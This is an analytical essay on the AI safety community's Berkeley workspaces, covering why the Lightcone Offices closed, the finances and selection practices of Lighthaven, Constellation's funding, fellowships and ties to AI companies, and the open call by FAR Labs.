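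Another reader wondered what the closure would achieve. As this reader understood it, the organisations in the office had raised money for a new one from the same funders within a few weeks, so their work would continue much as before. If so, closing the office did little to slow the growth Habryka was worried about. It did stop Lightcone from contributing to that growth, which is closer to what he had said he wanted.

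One commenter rejected the pessimism. This person had once put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 80 per cent but had lowered it to between 1 and 10 per cent after coming to think that researchers could solve alignment by ordinary trial and error. The commenter thought Lightcone had helped train useful researchers and had done a lot of good. Others replied that easy alignment would not by itself show that Lightcone had helped. One of them reasoned that if alignment is fairly easy, the safety work of the people Lightcone supported may outweigh whatever they did to speed up AI, but if it is very hard, their safety work achieves little and the speed-up still does harm. Habryka's doubts depend a good deal on alignment being very hard. The optimistic commenter nevertheless agreed with closing the office.

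### What the interviews changed

The thorough critic also complained that Lightcone had looked only at possible harms. That was true of most of what it published, but Pace told members that he had learned of several positive effects from his interviews, though he didn't list them. He also said that he respected everyone he had spoken to more than before and felt more hopeful about building things for the community.

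The interviews therefore shifted his view on whether such projects could work, but not on whether to close this one. Although he spent about twelve hours on them, they were a poor test of the office's value, because the people he spoke to still worked there and mostly stood to lose something if it closed. He also didn't mention speaking to anyone who had left because the office didn't suit them, or to anyone Lightcone had turned away.

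### Reasons neither man gave

Keycard figures show that the office was busy, and neither Habryka nor Pace said that people had stopped coming. They also didn't blame a particular scandal among the members or conclude that working in the same place is useless. Two years later, a member of the team wrote that Lightcone still believed in in-person infrastructure and had come to regret only the community it first invested in.

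Money seems a more plausible reason for the closure, since the FTX Future Fund, one of Lightcone's main funders, had just disappeared. The office cost about $116,000 a month, though one critic put the figure at $185,000, apparently by counting a year of staff time as a month's. Another commenter used the higher figure to argue that the same money could support 50 new people in Europe, but the true cost would have supported only about 31. This commenter guessed that the office had 30 full-time workers who would each lose a third of their productivity without it, so that it added the equivalent of only ten researchers.

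Pace replied that cost had little to do with the decision and that he expected Open Philanthropy would have kept paying. He doubted that money alone would produce 50 useful researchers, because people who take free money will try to please the donor without necessarily doing anything hard. He also said he was used to having two multibillion-dollar funders who couldn't find enough to spend their money on, so the office had not deprived anyone else of funding. That may have been right for most of 2022, but one of the two funders was gone by the time he wrote, and his colleagues were describing funding as scarcer. His statement about Open Philanthropy is only an expectation, but Lightcone did keep the office open for months after it began to lose interest in it, which an organisation that couldn't pay the rent would not usually do.

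### Where the members went

FAR AI's move is the easiest to trace, because it left to open FAR Labs. It moved quickly, which is consistent with the reader's remark about organisations quickly finding money for a new office. According to *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space*, the new office soon had about 30 members, most of them from four anchor organisations. By December it had about 40, as FAR AI reported in *What’s New at FAR.AI* (2023).

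Even if all 40 of those people had come from the Lightcone Offices, which is unlikely, at least 60 of the hundred or more people with lasting access must have gone elsewhere. Pace had set up a Slack channel where members could share their plans, and some may have rented their old rooms from WeWork, joined Constellation or worked from home. It is unclear how many did any of these, or where AI Impacts and Encultured moved.

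Short-term visitors to Berkeley also lost a place to stay, because Lightcone was closing the Lighthouses at the same time. Visitors had been able to book a room there for up to three weeks, often while working at the office or attending a retreat. Established organisations could raise money and rent another floor, but independent researchers and short-term visitors had to find a desk elsewhere and get an invitation to use it.

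## Lighthaven: what the same team built next

Lightcone already owned a hotel, the Rose Garden Inn, when Pace told members in January 2023 that the office would close. It had completed the purchase on 4 November 2022, a week before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and was renovating the hotel to house the office and events. The office never moved in, but the team finished the renovation and has rented out the site as Lighthaven since September 2023. If Habryka and Pace were right about the offices' faults, Lighthaven should avoid at least some of them.

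### Buying the inn

The main building is a pink-and-white Tudor-style house from 1905, which became a bed-and-breakfast in the 1970s. The property cost $16.5 million, according to property records cited in The New York Times' *The Rise of Silicon Valley’s Techno-Religion* (2025). Tallinn lent Lightcone the money at 5 per cent interest, with the property as security. Lightcone pays about $1 million a year in interest, which implies a debt of roughly $20 million, matching the purchase price plus the $3.3 million Tallinn lent for construction.

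FTX supplied the $1 million deposit. According to Habryka, it was due back around the time of the bankruptcy, when nobody at FTX could arrange its return. The New York Times reported that it was later returned as part of a court settlement. Lightcone Infrastructure confirmed the settlement in its December 2025 appeal for donations and put the help from Tallinn and SFC at $1.7 million, as an advance on Tallinn's later gifts. Tallinn expects to withhold half of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends for Lightcone until the amount withheld reaches $1.29 million.

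The team had nearly leased an ordinary office instead, but backed out when the landlord said the lift would be out of service for the first two months. A team member later listed the advantages of owning. They could cover the walls with whiteboards without asking permission, and turn a team office into a four-person bedroom in a day. With several buildings, Lightcone could hold a retreat in one while researchers worked in another.

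In mid-2023 Habryka valued the property at about $19 million, $2.5 million more than its purchase price, and wrote that $3.5 million of the building work had not raised its value. If the rest of the work cost as much as the rise in value, Lightcone had spent about $6 million on renovation by then. The project also used up donations from 2022. Habryka said that without it Lightcone would have had "a bunch of money" in the bank during the slump.

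Habryka estimated that owning the inn cost $1.15 million a year, slightly less than his figure of $1.2 million for two WeWork floors. Someone who had recently looked for an office in Berkeley replied that WeWork was an expensive comparison, and that the same floor area on an ordinary lease would cost $780,000 to $900,000. Habryka thought this was also a reasonable comparison, though his own figure included utilities and upkeep. His estimate also assumed that the property would gain 5 per cent a year in value, roughly offsetting the interest. But Lightcone can't use that gain to pay interest, and it had to put off one of the $1 million payments until 2025.

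### What the venue costs and earns

Lighthaven cost about $3.6 million to run in 2025, including that year's interest, and took in about $3.2 million from clients. Donors covered the difference, which is about $400,000 by these figures and about $500,000 according to Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser*. About $300,000 of the cost was property tax, and Lightcone has applied for an exemption that would bring a refund. Lighthaven needs a much smaller subsidy than the old office, where donors paid nearly all of the $1.4 million annual cost. Donors also paid the $1 million in overdue interest in 2025, so that year's cash shortfall was larger than these figures suggest.

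When Lighthaven opened, Lightcone quoted $100 to $250 per person per day for retreats and conferences, with discounts for projects it thought good for the world, some of which could use the venue free. In 2024 it began using a rule to negotiate prices with many organisations it already knew. The organiser states the most it would pay, Lightcone works out how much the event will add to its costs, and the price is halfway between the two. An organiser willing to pay $60,000 for an event that costs Lightcone $30,000 would pay $45,000.

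On average, organisers put the value of their events at about twice the added cost, as in that example, which makes the value a third more than the price. Lightcone Infrastructure applied this ratio to all its bookings and calculated that its $3.1 million of revenue in 2025 corresponded to about $4.1 million of value, more than the venue cost. The organisers had a reason to understate what they would pay, so the true value may be higher. But the ratio comes from organisations with existing ties to Lightcone, and other clients may value the venue less.

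The calculation also measures value by what the clients would spend, so it gives a reason to fund Lighthaven only to people who already think the clients are worth funding. Habryka had closed the Lightcone Offices because he doubted this about much of the community they served.

Lighthaven's future also depends on Lightcone's other work, which brings in little revenue. In December 2025 Lightcone had less than a month of funding in the bank. Habryka wrote that if it raised less than $1.4 million, he expected to shut the organisation down and begin selling Lighthaven. By June 2026 the fundraising page showed $1,457,155, and the total was probably higher because Lightcone also accepted donations through other channels.

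### The readers' puzzle

Early in 2025, a reader of the closure post wrote that they were very confused. Lightcone had thought its offices might be doing net harm, yet two years later it was treating Lighthaven as a priority. Lighthaven looked to this reader like the old offices with higher production values, and they asked whether the team had decided that the community was all right after all.

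Lightcone's reply, evidently written by Habryka, made no such claim but argued that Lighthaven works differently. It charges for most things, mainly hosts programmes and events, and has only 10 to 20 permanent residents, including Lightcone's own staff. He also called it more carefully curated and "a lot less insular", with large events for people from neighbouring communities. This is close to the continuous festival Pace had wanted.

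Lightcone had bought the inn and begun renovating it before FTX collapsed, and Habryka admitted that the original plans had changed substantially. He could have tried to sell it in 2023, and his reasons for keeping it were partly a response to the offices. He thought newcomers to alignment learned much faster from mentors and peers in person, and he wanted a more separate culture that bad actors would find harder to exploit. He hoped to meet many people through short programmes and then invite a few to stay.

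### Charging the users

Habryka believed that charging users made relations with them less "weird and sycophantic". People at the offices got a valuable desk for free, so they had good reason not to upset Lightcone. A conference organiser who pays the going rate can complain about the rooms or hold an event Lightcone dislikes. With $3.2 million of revenue, Lighthaven differs substantially from the offices in this respect.

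People who need a discount still depend on Lightcone to decide whether their work deserves one. About half the residents of Inkhaven, a writing programme it ran in November 2025, needed financial help with fees of $2,000 to $4,000. Lightcone also still depends on patrons. Tallinn is its main lender and still a major donor, while Open Philanthropy no longer supports it.

Charging also makes it easier to serve people whose work Lightcone considers dangerous. Lightcone included Mikhail Samin, a critic and former donor, in a list of outside opinions on whether to fund it. Samin objected that Lighthaven had hosted an event where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke. According to Samin, Habryka said Lightcone would also let AI companies hold recruiting events there, perhaps at a higher price. When the venue opened, a Lightcone employee had said that the team was mostly happy to trade with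 anyone and that shared views mattered mainly for subsidies.

One argument for this policy is that a company that pays more than its event costs to host helps fund the work Lightcone prefers. But one of Habryka's main complaints about the offices was that they helped OpenAI and Anthropic recruit staff. If Samin's account is right, Lighthaven would knowingly sell the same help with recruiting.

### Programmes instead of desks

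Lighthaven held more than 35 programmes and large events in 2025. Outside organisations ran nearly all of them, and Lightcone directly organised only Inkhaven and LessOnline, an annual gathering of bloggers. Pace had complained that an office is hard to experiment with. Events are easier, because Lightcone can change a conference the next year or drop it if it goes badly. LessOnline barely broke even in 2024, but made $50,000 to $100,000 in 2025 with about half as much work from the core team.

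Inkhaven also produced public writing, because its 41 participants had to publish a post every day. They wrote around 212 of the 748 posts on LessWrong that month, and their posts received an average of 50 points from readers, against 27.8 for the others. Readers may have been generous to a programme they knew about, and much of the writing had nothing to do with AI safety research. Even so, a daily publishing rule gets ideas to people outside the building, which shared lunches don't do.

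Lighthaven's biggest client was MATS, which booked the venue for five months of 2025 and paid about $1.2 million, well over a third of the venue's revenue. MATS participants had also used the old offices, where Pace had doubts about letting them stay so long. At Lighthaven, MATS selected its own participants and paid for the space, so Lightcone no longer had to decide whether each participant should get a desk.

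Sonia Joseph, a researcher at McGill University and Meta who spent the summer of 2024 at Lighthaven with MATS, told The New York Times that such programmes were a more important way into AI safety than academia. But the newspaper also described MATS as a possible route to jobs at AI companies, and reported that researchers at companies such as Anthropic often choose the participants. The article doesn't give figures for how many take those jobs. For someone who shares Habryka's view of the companies, it makes little difference whether the trainees worked in a WeWork or at Lighthaven.

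Lightcone Infrastructure says MATS is moving to its own space for summer 2026. Habryka expected the move to disrupt bookings in 2026 but eventually raise revenue, because MATS paid less per day than almost any other client. The move will also make Lighthaven more of an event venue and less of a workplace, though Habryka discussed it in terms of income and scheduling.

### The permanent residents

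The clearest difference from the offices is that only 10 or 20 people have lasting access, down from a hundred or more. Habryka wrote that he felt good about supporting everyone in the smaller group, but that he would have felt conflicted about doing the same for everyone the offices had supported, and would probably have thought it net bad. He expected the group to grow very slowly. A commenter on the 2025 appeal mentioned several resident scholars and some writers who had used a visiting position as a first step towards moving to the Bay Area.

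With so few residents, Lightcone can know each person's work and doesn't need to rely on their standing among effective altruists. It can therefore be more discerning about whom it admits, as Pace had wanted. This does little about Habryka's fear that the offices had created an inner circle and left people anxious about being excluded, because permanent places are now much scarcer and the same team still hands them out. Joseph remembered passing a locked door labelled "Eliezer Yudkowsky's Office".

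### Who comes through the gate

LessOnline drew more than 600 people in 2025. The guests included well-known rationalists such as Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander, as well as the economist Scott Sumner, the scientist Michael Nielsen and Patrick McKenzie, who writes about finance and software. Early events at the venue included a Topos Institute workshop on mathematical abstractions and Manifest, a festival about prediction markets. The old offices hosted nothing on this scale for outsiders, so Habryka's claim about neighbouring communities has good support. However, most of these guests were already readers or writers in the same online community. Habryka reported that LessOnline had led the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to decide he was a rationalist.

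Reporters saw a more closed place. The New York Times called Lighthaven the rationalists' "de facto headquarters" and compared it to a temple, noting a weekly meeting to read Yudkowsky's essays. Habryka refused the newspaper a tour. The religious comparison came partly from outside commentators, including a theologian and a Harvard chaplain, and a weekly reading group is weak evidence of a religion. The refusal shows that Lightcone controls who sees the site, but a private venue might turn a journalist away for many reasons.

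An outsider got in more easily in September 2026, when a friend took the writer Cassie Thornton to a Monday event. Thornton's *Public hands* (2026) describes soft-handed people enjoying "the world they have created for themselves". She had expected to be disturbed and was writing for a series about bad vibes in the technology industry, so the piece is better evidence of how Lighthaven looks to a hostile visitor than of who uses it. Still, getting in clearly didn't make her feel that the place was for people like her.

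### A multiplier for whom?

Habryka originally argued that an office multiplies whatever its users do, good or bad. Lighthaven is more selective about its residents, but its paying clients are a broad group, and Lightcone Infrastructure still justifies the venue largely by its effect on other people's work. Habryka guessed that "a solid 1%" of the thousand most important conversations in the Bay Area in the previous year took place at Lighthaven events, which would be ten conversations, but he didn't identify them.

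A donor who had given Lightcone $100,000 the year before declined to give again, for a reason much like Habryka's own in 2023. The donor thought the team multiplied other people's efforts "to a pretty insane degree", but that few people's efforts were worth multiplying. The donor also felt, without quite trusting the feeling, that the world would be extremely stupid to let Lighthaven close. They would have preferred someone else to take it over while most of the Lightcone team left to do research or build something new.

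## Constellation: from Redwood Research's office to an independent institute

Lightcone replaced its office with an events venue, but Constellation remained a permanent workplace and roughly doubled its floor space. It also separated from Redwood Research, changed its leaders and began taking applications from people without an invitation.

### Redwood's second project

In Constellation's early days, Nate Thomas was Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris its chief technology officer and Bill Zito its chief operating officer. When Redwood Research advertised for staff in spring 2022, its board consisted of Thomas, Paul Christiano of ARC and Holden Karnofsky, a co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy. People from both ARC and Open Philanthropy often worked in the office.

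Redwood described research as its main work and the office as an addition, and the two shared some staff. In its earlier advertisement, Redwood had been keenest to hire a generalist who would work for both.

According to anonymous critics of Redwood, the office covered about 30,000 square feet by March 2023, and staff from OpenAI, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Atlas Fellowship, which recruited talented young people, also worked there. The critics objected to the office's culture and to funders and grantees sharing a building.

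Redwood and Constellation also ran courses together. The Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) taught experienced programmers skills for safety research. In REMIX, a month-long programme, participants tried to explain how the inner workings of neural networks produce particular behaviours. The critics thought REMIX had brought in 30 to 50 junior people, so some less experienced researchers spent time around Constellation before it had its own fellowship.

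### The separation

In 2023, most likely in the second half of the year, Redwood handed the office to a new nonprofit, the Constellation Research Center. Open Philanthropy still called Constellation a project of Redwood when it announced a grant in June, but the new organisation had its own accounts by December. Cause IQ's *Constellation Research Center*, a profile based on tax filings, records a transfer of $4,341,360 from Redwood that year. The sum combined a grant Redwood had received for Constellation's use with other programme assets. According to Holdings' *Constellation Institute Inc*, another charity profile, the nonprofit's tax exemption dates from January 2024.

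The two organisations stayed close. Cause IQ lists the new nonprofit as a subordinate of Redwood Research Group. Thomas left his job at Redwood after two years to run Constellation, but *Nate Thomas*, a staff biography from Redwood Research, shows that he also chaired Redwood's board, so for a time he ran the office while leading the board of a laboratory with a strong interest in who worked there.

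The nonprofit has since renamed itself the Constellation Institute and calls its building a "research center". Its board had four members in April 2026, according to its job advertisement *Director of Business Operations* (2026). They were James Bregan and Thomas, both co-founders of Constellation; Owain Evans, who directs the research group Truthful AI; and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI. The advertisement did not list any of them as an employee of an AI company or of Constellation's main funder.

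### From Nate Thomas to an interim chief executive

By 2024, Constellation had a president as well as a chief executive. Its job advertisement that year, *Chief Operating Officer*, was for a post under the president with an initial team of ten. Thomas stepped down as chief executive sometime in the next two years. By March 2026, The Org's profile *Nate Thomas* listed him as a founder, adviser and former chief executive.

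In April the business operations advertisement listed Meghna Mann, the president, first among Constellation's leaders and named no chief executive. Nicole Ross ran the convening team, which organises events and brings in visitors. Eliana Du, a programme participant, worked as Ross's chief of staff that summer. In *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*, Du mentions helping Ross search for a chief executive. By December Ross was interim chief executive, according to Constellation, and Mann was no longer on the staff page. Alexandra Bates had taken over Ross's old post, also on an interim basis.

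There is no known public explanation for why Thomas stepped down as chief executive or why Mann is absent from the page. Thomas was still on the board afterwards, which is consistent with a founder's planned handover of a growing organisation but does not rule out a private disagreement. Ross previously worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, GiveWell and Coefficient Giving, Constellation's funder.

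### Grants and fees

Before the separation, donors funded Constellation through Redwood. Redwood's critics, who had shown Redwood a draft and received corrections, put its total funding at just over $21 million, including $20 million from Open Philanthropy. They thought about a third, or $7 million, had gone to Constellation. By their account, the space used by people from outside Redwood cost about $3.3 million a year after the second Open Philanthropy grant in 2022. Lightcone, by comparison, spent $1.4 million a year on one floor.

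Open Philanthropy's *Constellation* (2023) records a further $3 million for the office in June 2023, when people from roughly 20 organisations used it. Good Ventures, a foundation that finances Open Philanthropy's grants, dates the award to May in its own *Constellation* (2023). At the earlier rate, the award was a little less than a year's funding. The critics wrote that Open Philanthropy also paid Redwood to use the space, which made it both the office's main donor and one of its customers.

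The new nonprofit reported revenue of $5,958,891 for 2023, according to Cause IQ. Most of this was the transfer from Redwood, but $1,062,306 came from services, probably mainly fees for desks and offices. That was 38 per cent of the $2.8 million it spent, so Constellation relied less on donors than the Lightcone Offices had. The filing probably covers only the months after the separation, so it is a poor baseline for later growth.

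Open Philanthropy gave more after the separation. Its *Constellation General Support* describes an undated $3.2 million grant that followed the one in June 2023. Its *Constellation Programmatic Activities and Operating Expenses* describes two more grants totaling $16.75 million, which Good Ventures' *Constellation* (2024) dates to June 2024. Including the $7 million that came through Redwood, known donations to Constellation total about $30 million, nearly all from one funder.

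As its grants grew, Open Philanthropy went from paying for an office in 2023 to also paying for research, workshops, residencies and fellowships a year later. Holdings gives later totals of $13.1 million in revenue and $18.3 million in assets, but doesn't say which year they cover. By April 2026 Constellation had an annual budget of about $20 million and named Coefficient Giving as its funder.

### How large it has become

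Most figures for Constellation's size come from its own job advertisements, where it had a reason to sound impressive. The table combines them with the critics' estimate of floor area, the 2023 tax filing and the current staff page.

| Date | Space | People using it | Constellation's staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 30,000 square feet | Roughly 20 organisations | 13 |
| 2025 | Four floors | Over 100 people a week | Not known |
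| Early 2026 | Not known | Over 200 people a week | Not known |
| April 2026 | 60,000 square feet | 250 people a day, or over 250 a week | About 30 |
| Late 2026 | Seven floors | More than 25 organisations | 33 named on the staff page |

The 2025 figures come from Constellation's *Site Operations Lead*, and the count of over 200 people comes from Constellation's *Director Site Services*. For spring 2026, the business operations advertisement listed 250 researchers and experts working together each day, while Constellation's *Senior Business Operations Generalist* put attendance at over 250 people a week. Both could be right only if nearly everyone came in every day, so the weekly figure is safer.

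Constellation gives an even higher number in the material for applicants to its main fellowship. It promises access to more than 300 weekly visitors on one page and more than 300 weekly visits on another. The second figure could describe far fewer people, since someone who comes in five times a week makes five visits. Lightcone published a graph of its keycard data, whereas Constellation has offered round numbers. The growth itself is hard to doubt, because floor space, budget and staff all rose along with the claimed attendance.

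Estimates of staff numbers vary too. In April 2026 Constellation had about 30 employees and expected to have between 40 and 50 within a year. *Constellation Institute*, a profile on the jobs site Built In LA, already gave 49 by mid-2026. The staff page lists 33 people, and the higher figure may include others, such as the porters who restock snacks and clear dishes.

### Desks for organisations and individuals

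Constellation chooses which organisations get a long-term place. It offers short visits and ongoing access to "select individuals and teams working on AI safety". On an older programme page, Constellation calls this arrangement general hosting and offers it to people from nonprofits, universities, AI companies, think tanks and governments whose work doesn't fit another programme. Constellation charges for both short and long stays, but neither page lists prices or describes how staff choose between candidates.

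Individuals can be members without belonging to a resident organisation. The 2025 site operations advertisement mentioned "individual members" alongside research organisations and visitors. Constellation's older programme page also describes a year-long salaried residency for experienced researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs to pursue their own work. The residency would suit someone with a strong record but no employer.

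Many people come for only a few days or weeks. In 2025 a reader of the guide by ES and Vaidehi advised short-term visitors to just email. An introduction could be enough, as it was for the physicist who visited ARC. Constellation's convening team also sponsors some visitors. Through its Senior Briefings Program, staff bring in senior decision-makers from outside the field to learn about the risks of AI.

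People can also visit Constellation for events. It holds weekly seminars, and it ran a policy workshop over several days in August 2024 and a one-day workshop for people working in industry in November 2025. It calls its events "curated", which implies that staff select the guests, though people can register their interest in workshops. The events bring in some people from other professions, but attending a day of talks is a much smaller commitment than taking a desk, both for the guest and for Constellation.

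### Places people can apply for

The fixed-period programmes have the clearest terms. The table lists the latest published terms for the four programmes that Constellation runs alone or with a partner, and for one of the two company fellowships it supports.

| Programme | Length | What participants receive | Intended applicants | Published size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visiting Fellowship | 3 to 6 months | Housing, travel, meals and a desk, but no stipend | People already working full-time on AI safety | None |
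| Astra Fellowship | 5 months | $8,400 a month, a mentor and a research or travel budget | People moving into AI safety work | None |
| Generator Residency | 3 months | $6,000 a month, housing, travel and a project budget | Generalists, such as organisers and managers | 27 people in 2026 |
| Founders Residency | 6 months | Desks, advice and introductions, but no funding | Founders with a settled plan | 3 to 6 teams |
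| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Nearly 5 months | A stipend, computing support and a mentor | Outside researchers, engineers and practitioners | None |

In their published terms, all five programmes state who may apply but not how many people do or what share are accepted. A programme that takes one applicant in three could therefore have the same entry in this table as one that takes one in fifty.

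### Visiting fellows

The Visiting Fellowship began as the Visiting Researcher Program, which Constellation opened to applications in late 2023. It is for people who already work on AI safety elsewhere. In May 2025, Constellation sought applicants from outside the Bay Area who hadn't spent much time in its office. Ideal candidates already had funding and either a mentor or enough experience to work independently.

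Fellows continue their own projects. According to Constellation's *Visiting Fellowship*, no activities are compulsory, but Constellation generally expects fellows in the building at least three days a week. They may stay for no more than six months in any two years. A new group arrives each quarter. Constellation pays no stipend, but says it may arrange a paid residency or help find a grant if money is an obstacle for an applicant.

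Constellation's *Visiting Fellows* names five of the 2024 fellows, including Jaime Sevilla and Sarah Schwettmann, a research scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It also names Aishwarya Saxena, a lawyer with expertise in nuclear and international law who studied how liability and insurance could influence AI developers. The fellowship gave people who lived far from Berkeley or came from other disciplines access to the building, but they had to have already moved into AI safety.

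### The Astra Fellowship

Astra is the main route for people who haven't. Constellation announced it in the same post as the Visiting Researcher Program, and applications were due by 17 November 2023. The first fellows worked in Berkeley from 8 January to 1 April 2024. Constellation covered their housing and recommended them to AI Safety Support, an Australian charity, which gave each $15,000 for ten weeks of research. Four of the mentors, including Shlegeris and Evans, were also mentoring for MATS that winter, so the two programmes were partly competing ways to work with the same mentors.

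The second round began in January 2026, almost two years after the first. By then Constellation was advertising well beyond the forums. The USC Viterbi School of Engineering passed the call on to doctoral students in Los Angeles in *Berkeley Constellation Astra Fellowship Opportunity* (2025). A third round runs from September 2026 to February 2027. Fellows based in Britain can work from the London Initiative for Safe AI's shared office, and Constellation considers remote work in rare cases.

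Fellows now receive $8,400 a month, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*. Those in the empirical stream, who do machine learning research, also get about $15,000 a month for computing. Over five months, the stipend and computing come to about $117,000 for each of these fellows, not counting rent, food or staff time. By comparison, a desk and meals at the Lightcone Offices cost about $14,000 a year. Much of Constellation's $20 million budget probably goes to programmes like this one, so dividing the budget by the number of weekly users wouldn't give the cost of a desk.

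Constellation tells applicants that they don't need earlier experience in AI safety, which is more accurate for the empirical stream than for the strategy and governance stream. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* calls for strong Python programming and basic knowledge of machine learning and AI safety, which a capable engineer could acquire alone. *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream* describes the strongest applicants as having "deep familiarity with catastrophic risks from AI". It lists among its preferred qualifications experience of grantmaking or of cause prioritisation, which means comparing problems to decide which deserve money and effort. Cause prioritisation is a central activity of effective altruism, so someone from that movement is more likely to have done it than, say, an experienced civil servant.

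Applicants to both streams must name at least two referees, and Constellation encourages them to include someone from its own network when possible. Newcomers have no one in that network to name. Including such a referee is optional, and staff may give it little weight. But in the empirical stream, staff check references at the second of four stages, alongside a coding test, so an unknown applicant must pass that stage before reaching the longer work tests and the interview, where applicants can best show their ability.

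Of the 45 mentors, 18 work at Redwood, Constellation's former parent, or at Coefficient Giving, which funds Constellation. Redwood employs 5 of the 11 mentors in the empirical stream, and Coefficient Giving employs 13 of the 34 in strategy and governance. Most fellows work on topics close to their mentors' research, so these two organisations have a good deal of influence over what fellows study.

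### Generalists and founders

The Generator Residency is for people who organise and manage things rather than do research. Constellation started it in 2026 with Kairos, which runs training programmes for people entering AI safety. They estimated that research fellowships would take 2,000 to 2,500 people that year, compared with about 300 in programmes for other kinds of work, and said many organisations struggled to find good managers, recruiters and operators. They had spoken to about 30 senior people in the field, but they published the estimates to support a programme they were launching.

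They planned for 15 to 30 residents and took 27, who worked on their own projects between June and August with help from mentors. Seth Lifland and Jacob Brinton organised a three-day workshop for experienced professionals thinking of moving into AI safety. Chanden Climaco arranged to bring 40 champion debaters to Lighthaven for a weekend. Others helped existing organisations, including Constellation itself, where Dillon Nguyen organised events and Du worked for Ross.

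Constellation has also changed its programme for founders and made the entry requirements stricter. Its former incubator took people throughout the year for four months, including individuals who wanted to start an organisation but hadn't settled on an idea. In the autumn of 2026 Constellation replaced it with the Founders Residency, which runs from January to July 2027. Applicants now need a plan that they have tested with knowledgeable people, often through other programmes or fellowships. Constellation directs anyone still exploring ideas to Astra.

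Up to four people from each team can work in the building for free. Constellation takes no equity and provides no funding. It expects most teams to have funding already, but offers to introduce those without it to funders who make grants of $250,000 or more. Applicants provide references, and the strongest have one or two conversations with the programme lead.

Constellation justifies the residency by arguing that tacit knowledge, which people gain from experience but rarely write down, spreads mainly when people work near each other. A new organisation therefore gains from being in the building. This idea is familiar in economic geography and fits the evidence about Redwood's unpublished work. It also implies that being outside is a disadvantage, which makes the rules for getting in more important. The argument is weaker as a reason to believe that Constellation in particular has this effect,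 because it appears in an advertisement and comes with no comparison between founders inside and outside.

### Work for Anthropic and OpenAI

As well as Astra, Constellation's research programmes team supports two AI companies' fellowships for outside researchers, the Anthropic Fellows Program and the OpenAI fellowship. Its support for Anthropic's fellows includes research management, according to MIT's biography of Peter Wallich, one of the team's leaders. A research manager typically meets fellows regularly and helps them keep a project on track, while a mentor advises on the research itself.

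OpenAI (2026) announced its programme in April as a pilot for "independent safety and alignment research", to run from 14 September to 5 February. Fellows can work at Constellation or remotely, and each should produce something substantial, such as a paper, a dataset or a benchmark. They receive credits for OpenAI's models but no access to its internal systems. OpenAI told applicants to send questions to an address at Constellation.

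For applicants, the company fellowships are close to being further branches of Astra. The OpenAI programme had the same application deadline as Astra, 3 May, and runs over roughly the same months. Constellation lists two OpenAI researchers and one from Anthropic among Astra's empirical mentors, and notes that they take part through their companies' own fellowships, which Constellation helps to run.

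Constellation calls itself independent, and legally it is. It is not publicly known whether either company pays for its help. If they do, criticizing them could cost Constellation money. Even without payment, it has reasons to stay on good terms with them, because it needs their mentors and wants them to adopt the safety research done in its building. This could become awkward because Constellation would also like founders to pursue "independent ways to assess what frontier AI developers are doing". A resident team that published something damaging about OpenAI might share a lunch table with OpenAI's fellows. There is no known case of Constellation treating a critic of either company differently, but its published terms don't explain what would happen in a dispute.

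How much this matters depends on one's view of the companies. Someone who thinks they will build advanced AI regardless may want safety researchers to know their staff well and have some influence on them. Habryka complained that the Lightcone Offices had caused people to work at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he would presumably see the same fault at Constellation in a more organised form. Constellation doesn't hide that people take such jobs, and one of Du's tasks for Ross was to make a worksheet for people joining AI companies.

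Constellation depends most on its funder, Coefficient Giving. It would lose some fellows and mentors if OpenAI and Anthropic withdrew, but without Coefficient Giving it would have to replace most of a $20 million budget. Coefficient Giving's staff also mentor many of the fellows, so Constellation's independence from its funder is at least as doubtful as its independence from the companies.

### From invitation to application

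In its first two years Constellation mostly housed organisations with close ties to Redwood, its board and its funder. Courses brought in some junior people, but someone who wanted a regular place needed an introduction or had to make a good impression in a process that ES and Vaidehi described as opaque. With the calls for applications in late 2023, researchers elsewhere could for the first time read the terms of a stay of several months, apply by a deadline and expect an answer by a given date.

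Personal recommendations still count under the new system, and Constellation also invites people to refer candidates for the Visiting Fellowship. One Generator project may change how programmes share information about candidates. Bryan Sukidi, working at Kairos, has built Talent Commons, a directory where programmes can share data on applicants and participants who agree to it. Constellation and MATS are helping with an early trial. The directory could help a strong applicant whom one programme had no room for, even if they have no well-connected friends, but it could also spread one programme's poor opinion of someone to all the others.

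The places open to applicants are also temporary, though some Generator residents could continue for another three months. Constellation still selects the organisations and individuals with lasting access itself. A fellow who wants to stay can be hired by an organisation in the building, and Constellation's placement staff try to arrange this. Constellation expects most founders' teams to move out when their six months end, but says that some may remain connected as affiliates "where it's a fit".

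## FAR Labs: a smaller office with open applications and fees

Adam Gleave, the chief executive of FAR AI, founded the research nonprofit in July 2022. It had desks at the Lightcone Offices until the offices closed in March 2023. That month it opened FAR Labs in a space large enough to share with others, though FAR AI itself still employed only about a dozen people at the end of 2023.

In its newsletter for the first quarter of 2023, AI Impacts (2023) said it had moved to an office shared with FAR AI and other partners. It thanked FAR AI for organising the space and Lightcone for hosting it over the previous year and a half. FAR AI and AI Impacts, two of the three organisations with their main office at Lightcone's WeWork, were therefore sharing an office again within weeks. There is no known record of the third, Encultured, at FAR Labs. By December, according to *What's New at FAR.AI*, FAR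 Labs also housed several independent researchers and MATS, whose participants had filled many of Lightcone's desks in 2022.

AI Impacts also used its newsletter to ask for money to continue operating for the rest of the year. Because FAR Labs charges for desks, an anchor organisation that runs out of funds can leave it with a budget shortfall. Lightcone did not face this risk because its desks were free.

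### The open call

FAR AI spent the first six months on rooms, food and equipment. By October 2023 the office had about 30 members, mostly from four anchor organisations, and FAR AI invited others to apply. Ben Goldhaber posted the call, *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space*, on LessWrong. The EA Forum's *FAR AI* topic page shows that he also posted it there on 2 October.

FAR AI hoped to add one to three organisations focused on alignment and "perhaps a handful of independent members", bringing the total to between 40 and 50 people. That left room for 10 to 20 newcomers. Anyone could apply, but organisations had priority, according to a footnote, and independent researchers were competing for very few desks. Three teams of four, for example, would have taken 12 of the places.

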